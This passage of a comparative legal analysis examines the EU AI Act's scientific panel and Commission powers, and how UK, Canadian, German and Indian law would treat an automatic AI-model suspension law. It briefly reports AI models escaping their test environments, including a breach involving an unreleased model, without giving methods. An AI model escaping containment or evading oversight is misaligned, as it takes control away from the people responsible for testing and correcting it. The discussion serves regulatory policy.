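The scientific panel has up to 60 members, whom the Commission selects for expertise and independence from AI developers. It may issue a "qualified alert" under Article 90 if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a "concrete identifiable risk at Union level" or belongs in the systemic-risk class. A simple majority of members must approve the alert, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026). The panel must give reasons and describe the relevant facts.

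The Commission then "may" use its powers, acting through its AI Office and after informing the AI Board, which represents the member states. Article 90 sets no deadline for a response and does not require the Commission to explain a decision not to act. The Commission also does not have to consult the panel before designating a model. Among the four degrees of delegation, an alert therefore counts as advice, though the Act gives the advisers a formal right to raise concerns.

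The panel has a little more influence over the evidence. One third of its members can authorise a request that the Commission demand documents from a developer, but the AI Office may refuse the request. Under Article 92, the Commission can appoint panel members to evaluate a model on its behalf and can require access to the model, including its source code.

Article 93 contains the strongest powers. Where "necessary and appropriate", the Commission may request that a developer comply with its duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Act calls these requests, but the Commission can fine a developer that ignores one up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Before requesting measures to reduce a risk, the Commission needs an evaluation that has raised "serious and substantiated concern" of a systemic risk. Oddly, the clause on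 withdrawal, the harshest measure, has no such condition. A court would probably infer one from proportionality, the EU principle that a measure may not go further than its aim requires.

### Why the panel does not decide

*Meroni* offers a good explanation for this design. Applying Annex XIII means deciding whether a model with modest test scores and 50 million users matters more than a stronger model with few users. Applying Article 93 means deciding what a country's hospitals and software firms should give up to be safer. These choices require the wide discretion that the Court does not want outside bodies to have. The panel is also an advisory group without legal personality, and its members serve part-time in a personal capacity. Parliament can force the Commission to resign but has no similar power over the panel.

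Another possible explanation, besides *Meroni*, is that the Commission and the member states simply wanted to keep control. The EU uses the same division even where nobody doubts the experts' competence. For example, the European Medicines Agency's scientists assess new medicines, and the Commission decides whether to authorise them, nearly always following the scientists' advice.

EU judges have also limited how easily politicians can disregard expert advice. In 1998 the Council banned an antibiotic in animal feed, although its scientific committee had found no immediate danger to people. The manufacturer, Pfizer, sued and lost in 2002. The court held that scientists lack the democratic legitimacy to exercise public power, but that an institution departing from their opinion must give reasons of a comparable scientific level. If the Commission designated a model that the panel had cleared,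 the developer could rely on that rule. If the Commission ignored an alert, hardly anyone would be able to sue, as in the United States.

### Could an EU agency have the final word?

The 2014 judgment suggests that the legislature could give an AI agency some binding powers, but designation and withdrawal would not be equally easy to defend:

| | ESMA's short-selling power | Designating a model | Withdrawing a model |
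|---|---|---|---|
| Finding | Threat to markets or stability that national authorities have not dealt with | Capabilities or impact equivalent to the most advanced models | None stated beyond "necessary and appropriate" |
| Consequence | Two kinds of measure | Duties that the Act lists | Anything from a restriction to a recall |
| Duration | Three months, renewable | Indefinite, with reassessment on request | Not stated |

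Designation seems reasonably suitable for delegation to an agency, because the legislature has already fixed the consequence and comparing models' capabilities is mostly technical. The case would be stronger if Parliament and the Council ranked the Annex XIII factors and added an expiry date. The power to withdraw a model under Article 93 is poorly suited to delegation, because an agency would choose both when to act and how severely.

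Suppose an EU law let an agency suspend a model for up to three months if the model gave untrained people substantial help in making a biological weapon. This trigger would fall between the ESMA and Banco Popular cases. The Court could uphold the power by following ESMA closely, because "substantial help" is at least as precise as a threat to financial stability and the consequence is narrow and temporary. An opponent would cite Banco Popular and argue that switching off a widely used model distributes losses among people who had no part in the danger, much as rescuing a bank does. But that 2024 judgment interpreted a law that already required the Commission's endorsement, so it did not decide what powers the legislature could have given the Board.

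A cautious legislature could copy the banking procedure. The agency would adopt the suspension, and the Commission would have 24 hours to endorse or reject it. This procedure would be nearly as fast as a self-executing finding, and it resembles the arrangement that *Arthrex* permits in the United States.

Leaving the final decision to the Commission has a drawback that *Meroni* does not address. The Commission also negotiates the EU's trade relations, so it has reasons unrelated to safety for being lenient with an American developer. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that after the Commission announced a fine of €890 million on Google in a competition case, President Trump warned that the EU would pay "a very big price". An agency with no role in trade would have less to lose from such a threat.

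### The first months of enforcement

The Commission appointed the 60 experts on 1 June 2026 and gained the power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models on 2 August. A package of amendments known as the Digital Omnibus took effect on 27 July. It postponed duties for other high-risk AI systems and, according to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*, gave the AI Office sole oversight of AI systems that a developer builds on its own model. It did not change the designation procedure in Articles 51 and 52.

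The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes one set about safety, outside testing and monitoring, and another, sent to more than 30 companies, about copyright and training data. A developer that ignores a request or gives misleading answers risks a fine.

The panel's first substantial work concerned models that had escaped their test environments, as in the Hugging Face breach. It held a special meeting on 9 October and then contributed questions to new requests that the AI Office sent to OpenAI and Anthropic on 6 November. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the companies had reported incidents as the Act requires, but that the Commission had learned of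 some cases from the press. She said investigations could follow.

The panel met again on 23 November to plan its work on cyber, biological and other risks. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* mentions neither a qualified alert nor a designation. So far, the experts have influenced enforcement by suggesting questions, which requires no majority vote and gives the Commission nothing to publicly accept or reject. Uuk (2026) notes in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* that critics have complained about the pace and resourcing of enforcement.

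The escapes also raised doubts about whether the Act covers models that break out of testing, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and the Hugging Face breach involved a model that OpenAI had not released. But the Act also requires developers to notify the Commission as soon as they know a model will cross the threshold, and their duty to reduce systemic risks extends to risks from a model's development. If the exemption applies despite these duties, the Commission would have no power to restrict an unreleased model, even if the panel saw a concrete danger in it.

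## How do the United Kingdom, Canada, Germany and India treat expert triggers?

British and Canadian courts place almost no constitutional limit on what a legislature may delegate, while German and Indian courts expect the legislature to settle the important choices itself. A variant of the invented Act illustrates the differences. It suspends a model automatically, without a minister's signature, when a public AI institute publishes a finding that the model gives substantial help with a biological weapon.

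### The United Kingdom

British courts cannot strike down an Act of Parliament for delegating too much, because Parliament is legally supreme. They can stop a minister from using a delegated power for something Parliament did not authorise, which is called acting *ultra vires* (beyond the power). The other limits are political. For example, a House of Lords committee reports on whether each bill delegates too much, but Parliament can ignore its advice.

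A 2016 legal aid case shows that UK courts can stop ministers from using these powers beyond what Parliament allowed. A 2012 Act listed the legal services that the state would pay for and let the Lord Chancellor, the justice minister, amend the list by order. The minister tried to use that power to deny civil legal aid to people who failed a residence test. The UK Supreme Court unanimously ruled that this was ultra vires, or beyond the minister's legal powers, as UKSC Blog's *New Judgment* (2016) reports. Parliament had let the minister change which kinds of service were covered, but not exclude a class of people.

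A power to amend an Act by order is known as a Henry VIII power, after the king's preference for ruling by proclamation. Giving judgment in *The Public Law Project, Regina (on The Application of) v Lord Chancellor*, Lord Neuberger said that courts will interpret such powers restrictively if there is any doubt about their scope, according to Administrative Law Matters' *The Basics of Judicial Review of Secondary Legislation* (2016). He also endorsed the view that the more general the wording, the more likely it is that a minister's use of the power will go beyond what Parliament had in mind, even if it falls within the literal meaning of the words.

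The same approach limits a minister who defines a trigger. A 2022 Act let the Home Secretary define "serious disruption", the condition for police to restrict a protest. In 2023 Suella Braverman, then Home Secretary, made regulations that defined it as disruption that was "more than minor", although Parliament had already rejected an amendment to a bill that would have done the same. The Court of Appeal held that the regulations were beyond her power because "serious" sets a relatively high threshold, according to New Law Journal (2025). A minister with power to define "substantial help" would probably also exceed that power by defining it as any help that is more than minor.

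Drug control is the closest British parallel to hazard designation, and its experts have an advisory role. Under the *Misuse of Drugs Act 1971*, a minister must consult the Advisory Council on the Misuse of Drugs, or act on its recommendation, before asking Parliament to add a drug to the controlled list. Both Houses must then approve the addition. The minister can reject the Council's advice. In 2008 the Council recommended leaving cannabis in the lowest of the three classes, but the government moved it up a class. In 2009 the Home Secretary dismissed the Council's chairman, David Nutt, who had publicly criticised the government's drug policy.

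For new drugs, the minister can act faster by making a temporary order, which takes effect at once and lasts up to a year but lapses after 40 days unless both Houses approve it. Under the part of the Act headed *Controlled drugs and their classification*, the minister must still consult the full Council. If misuse of the drug poses an "urgent and significant threat", the minister need only consult the Council's chairman, or a member the chairman has chosen for the purpose. Hansard's *Misuse of Drugs Act 1971 (Temporary Class Drug) Order 2016* (2016) records a minister asking members of Parliament to extend control of seven stimulants for another 12 months, and thanking the Council for the advice behind the order.

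The AI Security Institute has no comparable legal basis. Ministers set it up in 2023, as the AI Safety Institute, inside a government department and without an Act of Parliament. City AM's *Kendall faces tough test to rescue UK’s broken AI policy* reported in September 2025 that three-quarters of the public wanted it to have statutory powers and that it had none. It also depends on others for access to models. The Trump administration prevented foreign testing bodies from examining American frontier models, and the institute resumed that work only in the autumn of 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*. If the institute published a finding today that a model was dangerous, the developer would have no legal duty to respond.

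The Labour Party promised binding rules for the most powerful models in its 2024 manifesto, but two years later neither Keir Starmer's government nor Andy Burnham's had introduced an AI bill. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* reports that the government rejected a "kill switch" and that Parliament's human rights committee called for new legislation.

In October 2026 the UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, promised to "legislate wherever necessary" and announced amendments to a cybersecurity bill that could require organisations to report serious AI incidents. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, objected that the plans contained "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers", according to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*.

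The most ambitious proposal is a bill from backbencher Alex Sobel that would ban artificial superintelligence. Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) reports that the bill defines this as an AI system able to cause serious damage to national security by neutralising or evading human authorities. Someone would have to decide which systems could do that, so the ban would depend on a forecast much like the one in the FRONTIER Act. Bills from individual members rarely become law without government support, which this one lacks.

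Parliament could nonetheless pass the automatic suspension law, and no court could annul it for giving the institute too much power. The developer's best argument would be that the process was unfair. In 2009 the Treasury barred British financial firms from dealing with Bank Mellat, an Iranian bank, over alleged links to Iran's nuclear programme. The Supreme Court held in 2013 that the Treasury should have let the bank respond first, even though Parliament had approved the order. Judges would probably expect the institute to hear from a developer before publishing a finding, unless the Act clearly ruled this out or there was no time.

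A minister who copied the temporary drug procedure would meet less resistance. The institute would advise the minister, who would suspend the model at once. The suspension would lapse unless both Houses approved it.

### Canada

Canada inherited the British approach through a case against Archibald Hodge, a Toronto tavern keeper who let people play billiards on a Saturday evening, when the local licence commissioners had forbidden it. Ontario's legislature had let the commissioners make such rules and punish people who broke them. Hodge argued that the legislature was only a delegate of the British Parliament and so could not pass its power on.

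In *Hodge v. The Queen* (1883), the Privy Council in London, then Canada's highest court, held that a Canadian legislature has the same full power over the matters assigned to it as the British Parliament has, and may entrust details to a body it creates. The legislature gives up no power by doing so, since it can abolish that body whenever it likes. Mortenson and Bagley attribute a similar view to the American founders.

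Canadian disputes about delegation tend to arise within arguments about federalism. In the Supreme Court of Canada case *R. v. Hydro-Québec* (1997), prosecutors alleged that Quebec's electricity company had dumped polychlorinated biphenyls (PCBs), which are toxic industrial chemicals, into a river in 1990. They charged it with breaking an interim order that the federal environment minister had made under the Canadian Environmental Protection Act.

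Under that Act, federal ministers assessed whether a substance endangered the environment or human health, and the cabinet could then add it to a list of toxic substances and regulate its use. In an emergency, the environment minister could issue an interim order first, but it lapsed after 14 days unless the cabinet approved it. Hydro-Québec argued that environmental regulation of this kind belonged to the provinces. It won in every lower court but lost in the Supreme Court by five votes to four, according to CELA's *Hydro Quebec decision loud hurray or last hurrah*.

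The majority held that Parliament could use its criminal law power to protect the environment, and thought the listing procedure helped confine the prohibitions to substances that were really dangerous. The dissenters saw the scheme as ordinary regulation, because nobody committed an offence until officials had decided which substances to control and how. They found it strange for the definition of a crime to depend entirely on the executive's discretion. The automatic suspension law is less open to that objection than the toxics law was, because Parliament itself would have described the dangerous capability and the consequence.

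Canada's Supreme Court considered the argument again in its 2021 ruling on carbon pricing. A 2018 federal Act put a charge on fuels and large industrial emitters in provinces whose own pricing was too weak. The cabinet decided which provinces those were, and the Act required it to treat the stringency of provincial pricing as the primary factor. Six of the nine justices upheld the Act. They held that the cabinet had to follow this guidance and the Act's purpose, and that judges could check whether it had.

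Justice Suzanne Côté agreed that Parliament could set minimum national standards for carbon prices, but she dissented in part because of the powers it had given the cabinet. One clause let the cabinet make fuel charge regulations that overrode the Act wherever the two conflicted. Côté thought such clauses unconstitutional because they let the executive rewrite a statute, which is Parliament's job. The majority replied that the Court had accepted them for over a century. A new government showed how broad the cabinet's power was in March 2025, when it ended the consumer charge through a regulation that set the rates to zero.

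Under the majority's view, Canada's Parliament could enact the automatic suspension law. A developer could ask a federal court to decide whether the institute's finding was reasonable and whether the developer had received a fair hearing. Côté's objection would apply only if the institute could also change the statutory definition of a dangerous model.

An earlier Canadian bill, the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, was more cautious. It would have let a minister order a company to stop using or offering a "high-impact" system if the minister had reasonable grounds to believe the system created a serious risk of imminent harm. The bill died in January 2025, when Parliament's session ended.

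### Germany's essential-matters rule and the Kalkar reactor

Germany's Federal Constitutional Court requires parliament itself to decide essential matters. These include anything essential to the exercise of basic rights and anything of great significance for state and society, as the Court explained in *Proof of vaccination (COVID-19)* (2022). Under Article 80 of the constitution, a statute may authorise the government to issue regulations only if it specifies the content, purpose and scope of that power.

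In Germany, no clear line separates essential matters from details. The more a matter affects the public, and especially their basic rights, the more precisely parliament must regulate it, according to parliament's research service (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, *Zur Verfassungsmäßigkeit der Regelung des Genesenennachweises durch Rechtsverordnung*, 2022).

Germany's leading case on technical danger concerned a fast breeder reactor, a type that produces plutonium, at Kalkar. The Atomic Energy Act allowed a licence only if the operator took every necessary precaution "in the light of existing scientific knowledge and technology". A farmer who lived within a mile of the site sued. An administrative court thought parliament should have set more concrete criteria for such a dangerous technology, and referred the question to the Constitutional Court.

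In *Kalkar Case 1* (1978), Germany's Federal Constitutional Court upheld the Atomic Energy Act because parliament itself had made the essential decision to allow nuclear power. Parliament could then use open-ended terms for the safety standard, since a fixed numerical standard would have become outdated and reduced safety. The judges compared three such terms. "Generally recognized technical rules" are the easiest to apply, since officials need only find out what most practitioners think, but they lag behind new technology. The "state of the art" keeps up better but is harder to establish. "Existing scientific knowledge" is the most demanding, and the judges thought it protected the public best.

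The Court also let the executive decide how much remaining risk was acceptable, the choice Justice Rehnquist wanted Congress to make in the benzene case. But it read the Act to require that the likelihood of an accident be as low as possible, and lower still as the potential harm grew. It added that parliament might have to reconsider its original decision if unforeseen dangers emerged.

*Kalkar* is encouraging for an AI law with a verbal trigger. Once a parliament has decided which danger to prevent, it can leave measuring that danger to officials who follow the science. But the officials in *Kalkar* were a licensing authority whose decisions people could challenge in court. The judges did not consider what happens when a scientific body's publication automatically changes the law, a question that arose during the Covid-19 pandemic.

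### Two German pandemic laws

In April 2021 the German parliament passed an "emergency brake" that relied on figures from the Robert Koch Institute, the federal public health agency. If the institute reported more than 100 new infections per 100,000 residents over seven days in a city or district, and did so three days in a row, restrictions began there two days later. People could not leave home between 10 p.m. and 5 a.m. without a listed reason, and a household could meet only one other person. The restrictions ended after five working days in a row below 100, and the scheme expired on 30 June.

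Germany's Federal Constitutional Court upheld the curfew and contact limits in *Federal pandemic emergency brake I (curfews and contact restrictions)* (2021). The complainants objected that a law taking effect without an official's order bypassed the executive and deprived them of legal protection. The court answered that officials still interpreted and enforced the rules, and that anyone could ask an ordinary court to declare that a restriction did not apply to them. It also found the trigger clear enough because local authorities had to announce when the restrictions would start and end.

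The judges also accepted the infection rate as the trigger. Parliament had chosen it because it gave the earliest warning. Because experts did not fully know how the virus spread, the Court asked only whether parliament's assessment was tenable. It warned that this latitude shrinks over time, because a legislature that could gather better evidence may not keep relying on its first uncertain forecast.

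The other law concerned proof of recovery from the virus. People who had recovered could enter many places closed to the unvaccinated, and a government regulation let their status last up to six months after a positive test. On 14 January 2022 the government replaced the six-month limit with a reference to a page on the institute's website. From the next day, the page set the limit at 90 days, so many people lost months of their status.

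| | Emergency brake (2021) | Proof of recovery (2022) |
|---|---|---|
| What the institute published | A count of new infections | The length of time a person counted as recovered |
| Who set the limit | Parliament, at 100 | The institute, at 90 days |
| How the limit could change | A new Act | An edit to a web page |
| Outcome | Upheld | Doubted by the Constitutional Court, then rewritten |

In *Verfassungswidrigkeit der COVID-19-Schutzmaßnahmen-Ausnahmenverordnung vom 14. Januar 2022* (2022), VG Ansbach, a Bavarian administrative court, provisionally ruled for two people who had tested positive on 9 November 2021 and wanted to keep their six-month certificates. It held that the government had handed an essential decision to an agency that could not make law. The agency could also change its web page at any time without a lawmaking procedure, so people would have had to keep checking it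 to know their rights. The city defended the arrangement as a quick way to follow new research. The court answered that the government could be guided by the agency's assessments but had to make the decision itself.

The research service had reached a similar conclusion two weeks earlier, using a different argument. The regulation's link to the web page was a dynamic reference, which the Constitutional Court allows in some cases. But a reference normally points to a rule that already exists for its own purposes, such as an industrial standard, whereas the institute wrote its page because the regulation required it to. The research service thought the link might therefore be a disguised transfer of lawmaking power that parliament had never authorised.

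A new German law required health and care workers to prove vaccination or recovery. It relied on a government regulation for what counted as proof, and the regulation in turn relied on the websites of the Robert Koch Institute and a second institute that regulates vaccines. In *Application for a preliminary injunction* (2022), the Federal Constitutional Court questioned whether this "two-stage dynamic reference" had a sufficient legal basis, and whether there was any good reason for the institutes to set the requirements instead of the government. The court still refused to suspend the law, because infection could kill vulnerable patients, whereas the workers could temporarily change jobs.

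State health ministers had already asked for the criteria to go back into the text of the regulation (Gesundheitsministerkonferenz, *Verlängerung des Status als genesene Person*, 2022). In March 2022 parliament went further and wrote them into the Act, including the same 90-day limit. It let the government depart from them by regulation to reflect new scientific findings, but only with the consent of the Bundesrat, the chamber that represents the states. The Constitutional Court upheld this version in April. It never ruled on the old one, so its doubts about that version remain unresolved.

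The German objection resembles the one in Pennsylvania's *Protz* case, except that the Robert Koch Institute is a public agency under the health ministry's authority. The Ansbach court still rejected the arrangement because of who had made the rule and how.

### How an automatic AI suspension would fare in Germany

The suspension law would fall between the two pandemic laws. As with the emergency brake, parliament would set the danger and the consequence, but the AI institute would have to decide how much help is "substantial", whereas the Robert Koch Institute only counted reported infections. If the AI institute could publish a pass mark and revise it on its website, a developer would compare the law to the one on proof of recovery. Parliament could protect the trigger by writing the mark into the Act and letting the government update it by regulation, as parliament did in March 2022.

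A separate difficulty is that automatic suspension would take away a developer's chance to be heard first. The Court accepted a self-executing law in 2021 partly because the realistic alternative was a government regulation, which would have given individuals hardly any more chance to be heard. For a single AI model, the alternative is an ordinary administrative order, which a developer can respond to before it is issued and challenge afterwards. The Court also requires a compelling need before parliament may pass a law aimed at particular persons. A general AI statute would not be such a law, though a company might argue that it came close because there are so few frontier developers.

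The simplest solution would be to let the institute issue the suspension as a formal order. German expert agencies already make binding decisions of this kind. For example, the Paul Ehrlich Institute, the second body in the vaccination dispute, licenses vaccines. But such a German law would probably conflict with EU law, because the AI Act gives the European Commission exclusive power to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models.

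### India

Indian courts distinguish conditional legislation, their name for contingent legislation, from delegated legislation, in which an official makes part of the law. The distinction goes back to *R v Burah* (1878). An Act had removed one hill district in north-east India from the ordinary courts and let the Lieutenant-Governor of Bengal extend the change to neighbouring hills. Burah, convicted of murder in those hills, claimed a right of appeal that the extension had removed. The Privy Council held that the legislature had made the law itself and left only its application to the Lieutenant-Governor.

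India also allows delegated legislation, but within limits. In a 1951 opinion on laws for Delhi and other territories, the Supreme Court held that a legislature may not give up its essential function, which most of the judges took to be deciding the policy and the standard to be followed.

The Court enforced that limit in *Hamdard Dawakhana v. Union of India* (1960). The Drugs and Magic Remedies Act of 1954 banned advertisements for medicines that claimed to treat certain conditions, such as venereal disease, or "any other disease or condition" the government specified in its rules. Hamdard, a maker of traditional Unani remedies, challenged the Act. The government defended the power to add diseases as conditional legislation. The Court cited the American *Hampton* case and disagreed with the government, because choosing new diseases extended the rule itself instead of determining when it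 took effect. Parliament had also given no criteria for the choice, so the Court struck out the power to add diseases and left the rest of the ban in place.

Parliament's 1963 response is a useful model for AI drafting. It put a schedule of diseases into the Act itself and restored the government's power to add others, on two conditions. The disease must either need timely treatment by a doctor or have no accepted remedy, and the government must first consult a technical advisory board on drugs. The first condition mattered more because the Court had objected to the lack of criteria, and expert consultation alone would not have fixed that.

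The automatic suspension law would have a good chance of counting as conditional legislation in India, because Parliament would have chosen the danger and the consequence, and the institute would determine whether a model met the description. If the institute could also add "any other dangerous capability" to the trigger, the law would repeat the fault in *Hamdard*. Indian courts have usually been more lenient since then and often find enough guidance in a statute's preamble or purpose, but relying on the preamble of an AI law would be an avoidable risk.

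Even if the institute's finding were classified as conditional legislation, the institute might still have to hear the developer. In 1998 India's Supreme Court considered a state government's decision to exempt a housing board from paying its employees statutory bonuses. The Court accepted that the exemption was a form of conditional legislation, but held that the employees were entitled to put their case because the exemption depended on objective facts and took a benefit from identifiable people. A developer facing suspension could make the same argument, since the institute's finding would also depend on disputed facts and would affect one company.
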